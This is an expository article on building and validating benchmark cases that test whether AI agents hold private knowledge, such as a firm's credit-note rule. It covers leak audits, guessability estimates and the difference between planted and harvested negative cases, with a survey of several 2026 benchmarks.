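# Testing whether benchmark cases require hidden knowledge or only general skill

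## What an admission test has to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. AI agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, with tools such as a file editor and a command line. Most benchmarks for agents measure general ability, such as whether the agent can fix a bug or book a flight. A smaller group measures whether the agent has a particular piece of knowledge that an outsider would lack. This might be a company's private accounting rule, a customer's standing preference, or a software team's unwritten convention. Such benchmarks can help show whether an agent's memory works from one session to the next, or whether the agent applies the documents that a company supplies.

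Each task in such a benchmark is a case. A case belongs in the benchmark only if a competent solver without the hidden knowledge fails it because that knowledge is missing. This cause is hard to establish because automatic grading usually gives only a pass or a fail, and a fail can have several causes. To rule out the other causes, designers run *admission tests*, which are checks that a candidate case must pass before it enters the benchmark.

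### An invented example

Suppose a firm wants a case about its bookkeeping. The instruction asks for a function that takes a list of invoices and credit notes and returns the total for each month. A credit note cancels all or part of an earlier invoice, so the function subtracts it from the total. The instruction doesn't mention the firm's rule that a credit note dated in the first three days of a month counts towards the previous month.

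Suppose a firm has an invoice for 1,000 dated 20 March, an invoice for 900 dated 10 April and a credit note for 200 dated 2 April. Someone who doesn't know the firm's rule will get 1,000 for March and 700 for April. The firm's books show 800 for March and 900 for April. The automatic check compares answers with the firm's figures, so the outsider fails.

That is the failure the designer wants, but a zero can have other causes, and nobody can tell them apart by the score alone. A solver might know the rule but lack the skill to apply it, for instance by moving a credit note of 2 January into December of the wrong year. The software around the model might cut it off before it saves its file. Or the task might be broken, so that even a perfect solution fails because the check calls the function by a name that the instruction never gave. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation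 of Coding Agents* (2026) describes real tests of that kind, which enforce an implementation choice that the task description leaves open.

By the standards of an ordinary benchmark, the invoice case is a broken task. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for command-line agents, treats a solution that assumes hidden knowledge as a fault, because the task writer knows the answer and does not notice that the instruction leaves part of it out. The objection is fair, and answering it requires a document that states the rule and evidence that the solver lacked only this document. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach by deliberately planting a private specification and studying the effect of access to it.

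### Terms

*Hidden knowledge* is the specific rule, fact or procedure that a case tests and the instruction does not state. In the example, it is the firm's rule about credit notes. *General competence* is what a capable solver can do from the instruction, the supplied files and common professional practice, which here means parsing dates, adding up amounts and giving credit notes a minus sign. The *default* is what a competent solver does unless told otherwise. In the example, it is to count each document in the month of its own date. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of assistants that have to ask for users' unspoken preferences, calls this the counterfactual default.

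A *clean idiomatic solution* meets every stated requirement through ordinary good practice without following the hidden rule, so it returns 1,000 and 700. The *reference solution* follows the rule and returns 800 and 900. It must pass the *hidden tests*, which are automatic checks that the solver cannot see and that grade each solution.

The designer writes the rule down in a *knowledge artefact*, a document that the solver receives in one condition but not the other. Much of the relevant research concerns "skills". In this field, a skill is a knowledge artefact containing written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent can load when a task calls for them. A *knowledge-free baseline solver* is a capable model, agent or person who attempts the task without the artefact. The *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools, files, prompts and limits.

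A *leak* is anything in the instruction, files, history or training data that reveals the hidden knowledge to a solver, such as a sample report in the project folder that already shows March at 800. A *shortcut* is a way to pass without having or applying the knowledge, such as copying the expected totals from a test file the designer forgot to remove. A *control case* resembles the others, but its default answer is correct. For example, if the credit note were dated 15 April instead of 2 April, the default totals of 1,000 and 700 would be right. A solver that shifts every credit note back a month would pass the original case and fail this control.

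### Synthetic and harvested negatives

A *negative case*, or *negative*, is a case that a solver without the hidden knowledge should fail. Designers get negatives in two ways.

A *synthetic negative* starts from a rule that the designer chooses and plants. Singh (2026) describes a typical one in *DreamBench-SWE*, a benchmark of memory in coding agents. In an early session, a reviewer requires exports from a certain module to carry a specific private marker. In a later session, the agent must write an implementation without being told the marker again, and its solution passes only if it reproduces the marker byte for byte.

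A *harvested negative* starts from a recorded failure, such as a failed agent run, a rejected change or a reverted commit. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports a failure that could serve as raw material. An agent's change to a web project worked and passed the functional tests, but it put certain closing brackets on a new line, against the project's formatting setting. All three quality judges gave the change zero for fit with the repository. If the agent could have read the convention in the settings file, the failure was one of general competence by the definitions above. To get a usable negative, a designer would have to show that the solver could not find the convention, or pick a different failure whose convention exists only in the team's habits.

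The designer of a synthetic negative knows the rule it tests but has to find out whether solvers fail because of that rule. A harvested negative comes from an attempt that failed, but the cause is unknown. For example, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) traces only about a third of a sample of rejected agent changes to an observable failure by the agent.

Neither label is standard, and other papers use "negative" in other senses. In *VeriContest* (2026) and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), both about checking programs, a negative test case pairs an input with a wrong output. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow skill documents, uses the word in the name of a task that is a control case, because the agent should leave the document alone.

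### The claim under test

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets a general standard called task validity, which requires that an agent be able to solve a task "if and only if" it has the capability the task targets. It adds outcome validity, which means that a positive result from the checks indicates success.

For a knowledge benchmark the "only if" carries over directly, since a solver without the knowledge should not pass. The "if" does not, because knowing the rule about credit notes does not enable anyone to write a working function. So the claim has to assume competence:

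*With the instruction, files, harness and hidden tests unchanged, the same competent solver fails the case without the hidden knowledge and passes it with the knowledge.*

Agents' results vary from run to run, so "fails" and "passes" have to refer to rates. Let *p*₀ be the share of runs that pass without the knowledge and *p*₁ the share that pass with it. The designer wants *p*₀ close to 0 and *p*₁ close to 1, and has to choose how close. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) take 0.7 as a high score and 0.4 as a low one in *Beyond Gain*, which is about when a library can retire a skill document because a model no longer needs it.

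A solver that returns 800 and 900 after reading the rule has shown it can parse the dates, handle the minus sign and save the file where the tests read it. A lack of those skills is therefore unlikely to explain its failures without the rule. This inference holds only if the two conditions differ in nothing but the rule, so Tian and colleagues keep the instruction identical to the byte.

| | Passes with the knowledge | Fails with the knowledge |
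|---|---|---|
| **Fails without the knowledge** | The result fits the claim. Keep the case as a candidate and run the remaining tests. | The cause is open: the task may be too hard or broken, the harness may interfere, or the artefact may be unclear. Repair the case or drop it. |
| **Passes without the knowledge** | The case does not require the knowledge, or the solver already has it. Change the rule or the hidden tests, or drop the case. | The artefact may mislead the solver, or the results may be chance. Repeat the runs, then revise the artefact. |

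When a solver passes in both conditions, the cause may be the solver or the case. The model may have learned the firm's rule in training, or the hidden tests may contain no credit note from the first three days of a month and so never test the rule. Wang and colleagues point out that one model's results are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. They look for another model whose score rises when it receives the document, which is evidence that the document contains something the task needs.

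The admission record should include both rates from the table, not only the gain *p*₁ − *p*₀. The gain is zero both when a solver always passes and when it always fails, and Wang and colleagues prove that no measure that is zero whenever the two rates are equal can distinguish these situations. The designer rejects the case either way, but the two situations need opposite repairs. A case that everyone passes needs a less guessable rule or sharper tests, while a case that everyone fails may need an easier task, a clearer artefact or a fix to the harness.

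An agent can pass a case without the knowledge and fail it with the knowledge. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) attributes some instances to unstable runs and others to documents that mislead the agent. In an online shopping example from *SkillAligner* (2026), an agent found the right loudspeaker unaided but failed after it received a document recommending short search queries, because it dropped the words naming the product type from its query. In the invoice case, an artefact that read "early credit notes belong to the previous month" could cause a similar failure on a control, since "early" might mean three days or ten.

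A case's position in the table depends on the solver and harness used to test it. Han and colleagues find that changing the harness shifts both the scores and the rankings of models. A later model may also learn the rule from published material, which moves the case to a different cell even if the case is unchanged.

### The tests in order

Designers can save work by running the cheap checks first, since a rule that anybody would guess is not worth building a case around.

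1. Guessability check. Before building anything, the designer asks capable models or people what they would do without the rule. This rules out rules that common practice already supplies, but it cannot rule out a lucky or better-informed solver later on.
2. Leak audit. The designer searches the instruction, files and history for the rule. A search can rule out plain statements of it, but not every paraphrase or hint, nor a copy in a model's training data.
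3. Knowledge-free runs. Capable baseline solvers attempt the finished case several times without the artefact. Repeated failure rules out a case that these solvers can easily pass on general competence, but it does not rule out a broken task or an obstructive harness.
4. Clean-solution check. The designer runs the hidden tests on the reference solution and on several clean idiomatic solutions, which should fail only where the hidden rule applies. This rules out tests that penalise those solutions for names or formats, but not faults that would show up only with a solution nobody wrote; as *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) notes in a related setting, checking one stored solution shows only that this solution fails.
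5. Solvability runs. The same solver repeats the case with the artefact, as in the fifteen-task study by Tian and colleagues. Reliable passes rule out an impossible task and a solver too weak for it, but not the possibility that something else in the document helped.
6. Shortcut search. Someone tries to pass without the knowledge by any available route. This can rule out the routes that the searcher tries, but a search that comes up empty does not prove that no shortcut exists, and neither does the good behaviour of current agents, as *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues.

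Changing a case can mean repeating earlier steps. If the solvability runs fail and the designer rewords the instruction, the new wording may contain a leak, and the earlier failures without the artefact apply only to the old wording. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* calls for re-auditing a benchmark's safeguards whenever the task files, the checks, the harness or the scoring rule change. For an admitted negative, this means restarting from the leak audit or earlier.

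## Choosing knowledge that a competent outsider would not guess

No case could test whether a solver knew a rule that credit notes reduce the total, because any competent programmer would subtract them anyway. The invented firm's actual rule is a better candidate because an outsider has no obvious reason to include a credit note dated 2 April in the March total. A designer can sort rules this way before building any task, and the papers on three recent benchmarks describe how this was done.

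### Asking what an uninformed agent would do

Wu and colleagues needed standing preferences for simulated users of a personal assistant. They kept a preference only if it was *counter-default*, meaning that a helpful agent that did not know it would plausibly act differently. For example, a user's preference for avoiding crowded or loud events qualifies because an agent unaware of it may well accept an invitation to a crowded party. A preference for flights that land before the meeting starts would not qualify, because a helpful agent would plausibly choose such flights anyway.

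GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, first receives a user's profile and a list of the assistant's tools. It writes about two dozen candidate rules, each with the default it expects from an agent without the rule. A program discards candidates that lack a field or name a tool that does not exist. GPT-5.4 then judges the remaining rules, with examples of good and bad rules in its prompt. A rule passes if GPT-5.4 judges that an agent without it would not already take the correct action, and that the rule corresponds naturally to a specific tool call that a program can check. Out of 496 candidates for 20 users, 340 passed. Because a rule must meet both criteria, the 156 rejected candidates may include some that nobody would guess but that no program could check cleanly.

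The weakness of this screen is that it runs no agent. GPT-5.4 only predicts what an agent would do, and it can see the rule when it predicts, which may make the rule look more obvious than it is. It also wrote the rules and defaults it judges, which may make it too lenient. Wu and colleagues later ran simulated agents on the finished tests with and without each rule, and 284 rules remained. One author examined 100 of these by hand and found 3 where an agent without the rule would still reach the correct action. That rate is low, but those rules had passed both the screen and the agent runs, so it is only weak evidence that the screen works by itself.

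### Hiding the document from a strong model

Han and colleagues mostly collected their rules from skill documents that developers had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. These documents mix special instructions with ordinary good advice. The *masked-skill check* separates the two by testing whether a strong model would behave as the document requires without seeing it, using only the task prompt and generic practice. Requirements the model would meet anyway are dropped as generic, and the rest count as skill-exclusive.

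A model can know the topic and still fail a skill-exclusive requirement. For example, a strong model knows that a web service should limit how many requests it accepts, but it may set the limit per network address when the document requires a specific limit per user.

The check comes at the end of a funnel that starts with 105,586 documents:

| Stage | Documents in | Documents out | What the stage mainly removes |
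|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and group by topic | 105,586 | about 15,000 | Documents with few stars (GitHub's bookmarks), and duplicates |
| Download under topic quotas | about 1,500, sampled | about 1,000 | Failed downloads |
| Automatic scoring | about 1,000 | about 400 | Generic documents without firm rules |
| Masked-skill check | about 400 | 80 to 150 | Documents without a skill-exclusive rule |

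The final benchmark has 79 skills, including some from two earlier benchmarks. More than 99.9% of published skills were excluded, mostly through popularity filtering, deduplication and sampling, not because they contained nothing an outsider would miss. Only the last stage tests guessability directly, and it keeps between a fifth and three eighths of the documents it receives.

The automatic scoring is a crude filter that makes this last stage practical. Each document gets two scores, each a weighted sum of features a program can count. The density score, with a threshold of 0.30, rises with words such as MUST and NEVER, numbered rules, and paired good and bad examples. The style score, with a threshold of 0.25, rises with named tools, constraints on the working process, and counterintuitive rules. A document has to clear both thresholds, which removes documents full of firm but generic advice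 and specific documents that contain little.

In the masked-skill stage, one model reviews every constraint in a document, and a second model from a different vendor challenges the resulting list. The second model is instructed to reason as an engineer who has never read the skill. For each constraint, it describes what a strong model would naturally do and rates how often that would match the requirement. The top tier requires at least three skill-exclusive constraints, two constraints that a program can verify, and coverage of two kinds of behaviour, such as tool choice and the order of steps. The lowest accepted tier requires one skill-exclusive constraint and one verifiable one. People spot-check 10% of the labels.

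Han and colleagues repeat the check for every pairing of a task with a requirement, since a prompt can make a rule easier to guess. At least two reviewing models from different families must agree that the requirement is hard to reach without the skill, and one credible alternative route is enough to remove its exclusive status. Each scored item also has a written explanation of what a model without the skill would probably do, what the skill requires instead, and why the two conflict. If nobody can write a concrete explanation, the item is removed or no longer counts. Han and colleagues added the explanations after an audit found items that rewarded ordinary good engineering. Each rule needs one sentence, and any designer could copy the practice.

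Despite these precautions, the check still relies largely on models' opinions. Its name in the selection guideline is "masked-test prediction", and reviewers are instructed to judge what a model without the skill would do.

The benchmark's results suggest that some of its requirements can be guessed. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, the model Kimi-K2.6 opened the relevant skill document in 33.7% of runs. Its compliance score, the weighted share of prescribed requirements that it met, averaged 0.447 over all runs and 0.576 over the runs in which it opened the document. Its average in the other runs was therefore about 0.38 (0.337 × 0.576 + 0.663 × 0.38 ≈ 0.447), so it met more than a third of the requirements by weight without opening the document. The same calculation gives similar figures for three other models in Claude Code. Some of this compliance may come from the skill's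 name and short description, which every agent sees, or from lenient grading. Even so, meeting one of these requirements is poor evidence that an agent has read the document.

### Withholding the rule and watching

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on observing what coding agents do unprompted, rather than only predicting it. The benchmark tests whether agents follow rules in places such as system prompts and project files. Because an agent that obeys a rule might have done the same thing without it, the 642 rules in the benchmark's library are labelled by their relation to unprompted behaviour: 115 agree with it (18%), 282 oppose it (44%) and 245 are neutral (38%).

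To get such a label by observation, they ran tasks with the rule withheld on nine model versions and accepted a label when at least five agreed. Only 287 rules have a recoverable result of this kind. Of those, 106 (37%) agree with unprompted behaviour, 170 (59%) oppose it and 11 (4%) are neutral. Most of the other labels come from earlier curation, and some have no known origin. Almost all the neutral labels come from curation.

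Huang and colleagues based their library partly on instruction files from public software projects. Without being told the rules, models followed 37% of those with a recoverable result. A designer who copied rules from such files without screening them could expect many useless cases.

Scores also differ by label. All 12 models that Huang and colleagues evaluated did worse on the opposing rules than on the whole set, by an average of 5.81 percentage points. The whole set includes the opposing rules, which account for about 52% of the verdicts, so the gap between opposing rules and all others is larger, at roughly 12 points (5.81 divided by 0.48). The agents were given every rule in these runs, so the gap measures failure to follow rules rather than missing knowledge, but it shows how much credit a benchmark can give for habits.

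A majority of five in nine is too weak a standard for admitting a negative case. A rule can be labeled "opposes" even if four of the nine versions followed it without being told about it, and a case built on that rule could have a *p*₀ (the pass rate without the knowledge) of more than 0.4. A designer of negative cases would want all nine versions, or nearly all, to depart from the rule.

The three screens also differ in how much work they require. Prediction needs a few model calls and no task, while observation needs a working task in which the rule can matter. It makes sense to predict first and run tasks only for the rules that pass that screen.

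### Arbitrary conventions and difficult procedures

All three screens test what solvers do now. A rule can pass them for either of two reasons, and how long the case will last depends on which reason applies.

The rule may be an arbitrary convention. The firm's books would be just as sound with a limit of four days instead of three, so no amount of skill would let a solver derive the number three from the instruction. Singh's private marker, which the agent must reproduce byte for byte, is an extreme example.

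The rule may instead be a difficult procedure that follows from reasons a solver can work out. Suppose a document on changing a live database prescribes adding the new column, copying the data across in small batches, and only then switching the program over. A weak model may do everything at once and bring the service down, while a stronger one can work out the order from the need to keep the service running. A case built on this procedure passes the masked-skill check with the weak model and fails it with the strong one, although nobody has leaked the document. A solver that succeeds on such a case may have known the procedure or may have worked it out.

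To tell hidden knowledge from a rule that general skill could derive, designers can ask whether another competent organisation could have adopted a different rule and lost nothing. They can also put the test question to solvers of increasing strength, or give one solver more time to think. If the share of correct answers rises, the rule is derivable.

Many real rules combine something a competent outsider could guess with something they could not. Accountants know that transactions close to the end of a month raise questions about which month they belong to, so an experienced solver might think of a grace period unaided, but nobody can derive its length. The correct answer to a case should therefore depend on that length. In the current example it does not, because the only credit note is dated 2 April and a solver who invents a five-day period gets the firm's totals.

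Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) went furthest towards hiding arbitrary details in *ICAE-Bench*. Their benchmark asks agents to build software from incomplete requirements, made by hiding parts of a detailed specification of an existing open-source project. In the mildest of its three versions, a model extracts every behavioural constraint from the specification and then picks at most three to hide. Its instructions restrict it to "the most unguessable literals", which are exact values such as deliberate typos, unexplained numbers and sentinel values (special outputs such as −1 that signal a condition like "nothing found"). The instructions forbid hiding the names of actions and parameters, default values or descriptions of features.

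A misspelt string is about as hard to guess as a rule can be, but the solver only has to copy it, so the case tests access to the knowledge and hardly tests its application. Results on typos may also not carry over to the rules that firms care about, most of which have some reason behind them. And since the projects are public, a model may have seen the string in training and so know it without having to guess.

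The tasks also differ in whether the solver can see the gap. Peng and colleagues replaced each hidden value with a vague phrase, so an attentive agent can see that something is missing and ask about it. Nothing in the invoice task hints at a three-day rule, so the agent will hand in its totals with full confidence. Both kinds of rule can give a *p*₀ near 0, but a failure on the vague phrase can also mean that the agent noticed the gap and did nothing about it.

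For most purposes, the best compromise seems to be a rule like the firm's, with an understandable aim and an arbitrary detail. It resembles real company knowledge, and even a better reasoner could not deduce the detail that determines the answer.

### How often a guess succeeds

A solver can sometimes guess a rule that has few plausible values. Let *g* be the probability that a solver without the rule passes the hidden tests. If there are *k* plausible values and a solver is equally likely to choose any of them, then *g* = 1/*k*. If a benchmark scores the best of *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one lucky pass is 1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ.

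| Plausible values | Chance of passing in one attempt | Chance of at least one pass in five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 97% |
| 4 | 25% | 76% |
| 10 | 10% | 41% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% |

Rules with two or four options are common. Some of the preferences in Wu and colleagues' work depend on a choice from a closed list, and two depend on whether the agent asks for confirmation before it acts. On 100 cases with four equally likely options each, an uninformed solver that gets the rest of the task right would pass 25 on average. For such a solver, *p*₀ cannot fall below *g*, so a designer who wants *p*₀ under 0.05 can rule out cases with so few options without running them.

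Solvers rarely choose evenly, though, so *g* can be lower or higher than the number of alternatives suggests. If nine in ten solvers take the default, a rule that requires the only alternative has a *g* of 0.1, not 0.5. A rule that requires a popular round number, such as a 30-day limit, has a higher *g*. Asking several models or people an open question and counting the matching answers gives a better estimate. The question must not mention the rule. For example, "Which month does each document belong to?" is usable, but "Would you apply a three-day limit?" reveals the rule.

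*g* depends on the case as well as the rule. Suppose one solver in ten thinks of moving early credit notes back a month, and those solvers are equally likely to choose a limit of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 days. With the single credit note of 2 April, four of the five limits give the firm's totals, so *g* is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the case instead has one credit note dated 3 April and another dated 4 April, only the three-day limit works, and *g* falls to 0.02.

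Another way to lower *g* is to require several independent rules at once. With three yes-or-no rules instead of one, the chance of guessing correctly at even odds falls from 1/2 to 1/8. The drawback is that a failure no longer shows which rule the solver lacked.

### The dispute over withheld information

A solver cannot work out a rule that passes all these tests, and many benchmark designers regard that as a defect. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had practising engineers write 100 change requests for real codebases, on the principle that difficulty must come "from reasoning, never from withheld information". Their brief forbids facts that appear nowhere in the repository. It also forbids tasks with a single acceptable implementation that the prompt does not signal, which fairly describes the invoice case for an uninformed solver. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent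 Benchmark Task* likewise counts assumed inside knowledge as a fault.

The same brief allows unwritten conventions that the agent can discover. If error messages in every module follow the same naming pattern, an agent that reads a few modules can follow it too, even if no document describes it. Vrdoljak and colleagues count this discovery as part of the engineering skill they want to measure.

These restrictions are right for a benchmark of general ability. A programmer who fails the invoice case because she doesn't know the three-day rule may be excellent, and marking her down on a leaderboard would mislead its readers.

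The reply is that a planted rule is legitimate when its presence is the declared experimental variable. The uninformed solver in the study by Tian and colleagues serves as a control, like the untreated group in a drug trial, so its failure does not count against it. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that a valid test of whether an assistant asks about preferences must withhold them. If the preference were already in the conversation, success would show only that the assistant can recall it. Peng and colleagues reduce the problem by using a simulated user who has an answer for every hidden fact and gives it if the agent's question is specific enough.

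This reply works only if the benchmark includes the informed condition or gives the solver a way to get the knowledge. Otherwise, its scores would rank models by luck and by what they happened to see in training. Readers of the results also need to see the declaration, because a pass rate measured without the knowledge looks like an ordinary ability score once someone copies it into a table.

The two positions lead to opposite judgments of the same convention. Vrdoljak and colleagues consider a pattern that an agent can pick up from the supplied files a good source of difficulty, but such a pattern disqualifies a negative case. Removing every trace of the pattern from the files makes the negative case usable, but it also produces a task that ExpertCrowd-SWE would reject. The designer therefore has to decide what claim the benchmark should support before choosing the rules.

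| Benchmark or study | How the solver can get the knowledge | What its scores can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | By reading the repository | Engineering skill in an unfamiliar codebase, including finding its conventions |
| Peng and colleagues | By asking a simulated user during the task | Skill at recovering missing requirements and building them in |
| Wu and colleagues | By asking in earlier sessions, before any task needs the answer | Whether an assistant acquires preferences ahead of time |
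| Han and colleagues | By opening a document after seeing its name and description | Whether an agent recognises a relevant document and follows it |
| Huang and colleagues | It stands in the agent's instructions | Compliance with rules, including rules that oppose the agent's habits |
| Tian and colleagues | The solver receives it in one condition only | The effect of having the specification |

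These benchmarks differ in how strongly a low score indicates missing knowledge. When Wu and colleagues gave agents the relevant preference, success rose by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so most failures in their benchmark come from not having it. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, an agent can learn a hidden constraint and still fail to build software that satisfies it. When they let the model GLM-5.1 ask up to 24 questions instead of 16, it recovered more of the hidden constraints (71.4%, up from 63.8%), but its pass rate fell from 37.4% to 34.4%.

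## Building cases from planted rules and from recorded failures

A case needs a rule that no outsider would guess and a task in which that rule changes the answer. For synthetic negatives, the designer plants the rule and writes every file knowing the answer, so the answer can slip into the files. For harvested negatives, the designer starts from a recorded failure and usually finds that it had a cause other than a hidden rule, or that nobody recorded the cause.

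### From a planted rule to a working task

One task that Tian and colleagues built is to compute product costs from a bill of materials, which lists the parts and subassemblies in each product. The answer depends on four private conventions: overhead is 12%; it compounds at every level of assembly instead of applying once; a part at the bottom of the list with no price costs 0.00; and a circular reference, where a subassembly contains itself, gets the value −1.00.

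The instructions in these tasks describe the inputs, the output format and the criteria for success, but not how the company computes its figures. They refer to the conventions only as "the established in-house specification" and tell the solver to apply common conventions if it has no specification. Without that fallback clause, an uninformed solver might just report that a document is missing, and the designer wouldn't learn what the solver does by default. But the wording also reveals that a specification exists, so the solver may search the file system for it. The invoice instruction doesn't mention a specification, which is closer to how newcomers encounter unwritten rules at work.

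The knowledge artefact contains definitions, reference tables and small utility functions, but never a script that solves the whole task. With a full script, a pass would show only that the solver can run it. Some of the utility functions implement difficult algorithms, such as a particular estimate of how much a share price fluctuates. Tian and colleagues call these *operator gates*. A capable solver can derive them, so lasting negatives need *convention gates* such as the 12%.

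Next, the data must include cases where each convention changes the result. Suppose a part costs 100 and belongs to a subassembly, which belongs to the finished product. The part adds 125.44 to the product's cost if overhead compounds over the two levels, but 112 if overhead applies once. In a product with only one level, both readings give 112, so the data must include at least one product with two levels. They must also include a circular reference and a part without a price.

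Tian and colleagues compute the expected answers with separate Python programs instead of writing them by hand, and compare numbers within a small tolerance, typically 0.0001. Computing the answers lets a designer change the data without recalculating them by hand. But if whoever writes a program misreads the rule, the hidden tests will contain the same error. A second person can guard against this by writing a solution from the artefact alone and comparing the results.

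It also helps to write the default solution at this stage and compare its output line by line with the reference solution's. For the invoices, only the March and April totals should differ. If nothing differs, the data don't include a case where the rule changes the result. If other months differ, one of the programs has a bug or the rule does more than the designer intended.

### Searching for leaks

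Before any solver sees the task, the designer searches it for the rule. Tian and colleagues use a static scan, which reads files without running them, to search the instruction and the environment data for the planted constants and any mention of the artefact. They have scripts for nine of their fifteen tasks and claim no automated coverage for the other six.

A leak can be in many places, and some of them are easy to forget:

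| Where | What a leak could look like in the invoice case | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and output format | A column for "accounting month" beside one for "document date", which suggests that the two can differ | Read every field name as an outsider would |
| Supplied files | A sample report with March at 800 | Search for the expected outputs as well as the rule |
| Comments and visible tests | A comment such as "early credit notes: ask finance" | Search for words on the topic and read each hit |
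| Version history | An old commit in which the designer saved and then deleted the reference solution | Search every commit, or replace the history with a single new one |
| Harness | An empty folder that still bears the artefact's name | List the files and settings inside the running environment |

The search terms have to include every form the rule could take, such as "3", "three", "third" and "day < 4" for the three-day limit, or "0.12" and "1.12" for the 12% overhead. A search for the digit 3 will match nearly every file, so someone has to read through the hits. A long private marker like the one in Singh's benchmark is much easier to find, because a single search finds every exact copy. Scanning therefore works best on rules like this marker, which least resemble real company knowledge.

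Even a complete list of terms won't catch a paraphrase. The note "late corrections belong with the period they correct" contains no numbers and doesn't mention credit notes or months, but a careful reader can infer from it which way to move the amount. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat a clean scan as evidence, but not a guarantee, that the rule is absent.

Indirect clues are harder still, because the rule may not appear in words. Suppose the project folder contains last year's invoices and the firm's monthly totals, and no single line reveals the rule. A solver that recomputes the totals will find that some months don't match, and that moving the early credit notes back to the previous month fixes them. If the data include credit notes dated on the third and on the fourth of a month, the solver can even recover the exact limit.

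A model can help to find such clues. The designer gives it everything the solver will see and asks directly which month an early credit note belongs to in this firm, then asks the same question without the files. If the model gives the right answer more often with the files, the files leak the answer. If it does equally well either way, its success comes from guessing or from training data. The question is more direct than anything in the real task, so if the model can't answer it even with the files, that is fairly good evidence that there is no leak, at least for solvers no stronger than that model.

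Material from earlier benchmarks also needs to be checked for leaks. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests whether language models can review hardware designs. One source supplied 274 faulty designs, and Mahmud removed eight of them for leaks. In six, the specification contained a hint, and in two, a comment in the correct version gave away the answer.

### Why most rejected changes are no use

Using recorded failures seems to avoid the work of inventing tasks. Coding agents now send many *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. A rejected pull request comes with a real codebase, a real attempt and sometimes a reviewer's explanation. The hope is that many were rejected because the agent didn't know how the project does things.

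In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests from a collection of more than 33,000 pull requests by five coding agents. They assigned a primary reason for rejection to each of the 562 they could still open. None of their categories is specifically for missing project knowledge, so a benchmark designer has to work out which categories could include rejections caused by it.

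| Recorded reason | Pull requests | Could missing project knowledge be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without meaningful human reaction | 228 | Nobody recorded a reason |
| Another pull request already did the work | 142 | No, and the change may have been fine |
| Failed the automated build or tests | 99 | Yes, if a check enforces an unwritten rule |
| Incorrect or incomplete | 34 | Yes, if the missing part was an unwritten requirement |
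| Maintainers did not want the feature | 24 | Yes, if they were applying a standing policy |
| Only setup content, disregard of reviewers' instructions, or a licence problem | 26 | Hardly ever |
| Misunderstood task, or wrong branch | 9 | Sometimes |

The first two rows account for 370 of the 562 pull requests, or 66%. With the 26 in the sixth row, about 70% give a designer nothing to build a case from. The remaining 166 might be usable, but 99 of those failed a build or test, which can happen for ordinary reasons such as a typing error. The clearest example of missing project knowledge that Ehsani and colleagues quote is a maintainer's comment that changes should go to the "develop" branch. Only two pull requests are in this wrong-branch category, and many projects name the correct branch in their guide for contributors.

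Some of the 228 unreviewed changes may well have broken a project rule. A maintainer who sees an obvious breach might close the request without explaining why. To build a case from such a change, the designer would have to supply the explanation, and nothing in the record would support it.

Rejected security changes show a similar pattern. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, classified 219 of them. Maintainers closed 38.8% without feedback, and another 12.3% were closed after a period of inactivity. Bugs and broken interfaces account for 10.5%, poor design for 5.9% and code style for 3.7%. One would expect to find unwritten conventions under design and style, which together account for 21 changes. All 219 changes come from the same collection that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker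 evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

A reviewer's explanation may also be impossible to turn into a rule. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict human verdicts, including whether maintainers merged a pull request. Some models could use only written criteria and automatic checks, while others also learned directly from the texts. In software tasks the second kind predicted better, by an estimated 8% to 28% of the preference the researchers measured. They avoid calling this margin tacit knowledge, but it suggests that some verdicts may depend on things nobody can write down. Without a written rule, a benchmark designer has no artefact to give the informed solver.

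### A failure caused by unwritten contracts

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of the right kind in detail. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, running the model DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1% of the tasks in a benchmark of specialised codebases at the first attempt. Giving the agent the source code of everything the correct solution depends on raised this only to about 23%. Summaries of what that code does helped very little more.

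In the task they examine, the agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine. The engine turns passages of text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that software can compare, and passes the best matches to a language model. The agent's function ran without error and returned an engine, but it passed none of the tests. Jiang and colleagues trace this to two unwritten contracts between parts of the project:

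- The project wraps each user's question in a fixed template before turning it into a vector. The engine has to wrap the stored passages in the same template, or questions and passages won't match properly. The agent left the passages as they were.
- Other parts of the program find their language model through a shared router. The new function has to register its model there. The agent didn't do this, so those parts silently fell back on a default model.

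The agent never looked for either contract and showed no sign in its reasoning of noticing that anything was missing. This failure is the real-life counterpart of the invoice case.

It is less clear that the contracts count as hidden knowledge. No comment or document states them, but the code that relies on them is in the repository. An agent could find the template by reading how the project handles questions, see that the later stages use the router, and infer what the new function must do. If a stronger agent does this, the first agent failed because it lacked general skill. Jiang and colleagues' experiment suggests that such inferences are difficult for one agent with one model, so a designer in late 2026 would have to repeat it with better agents and models.

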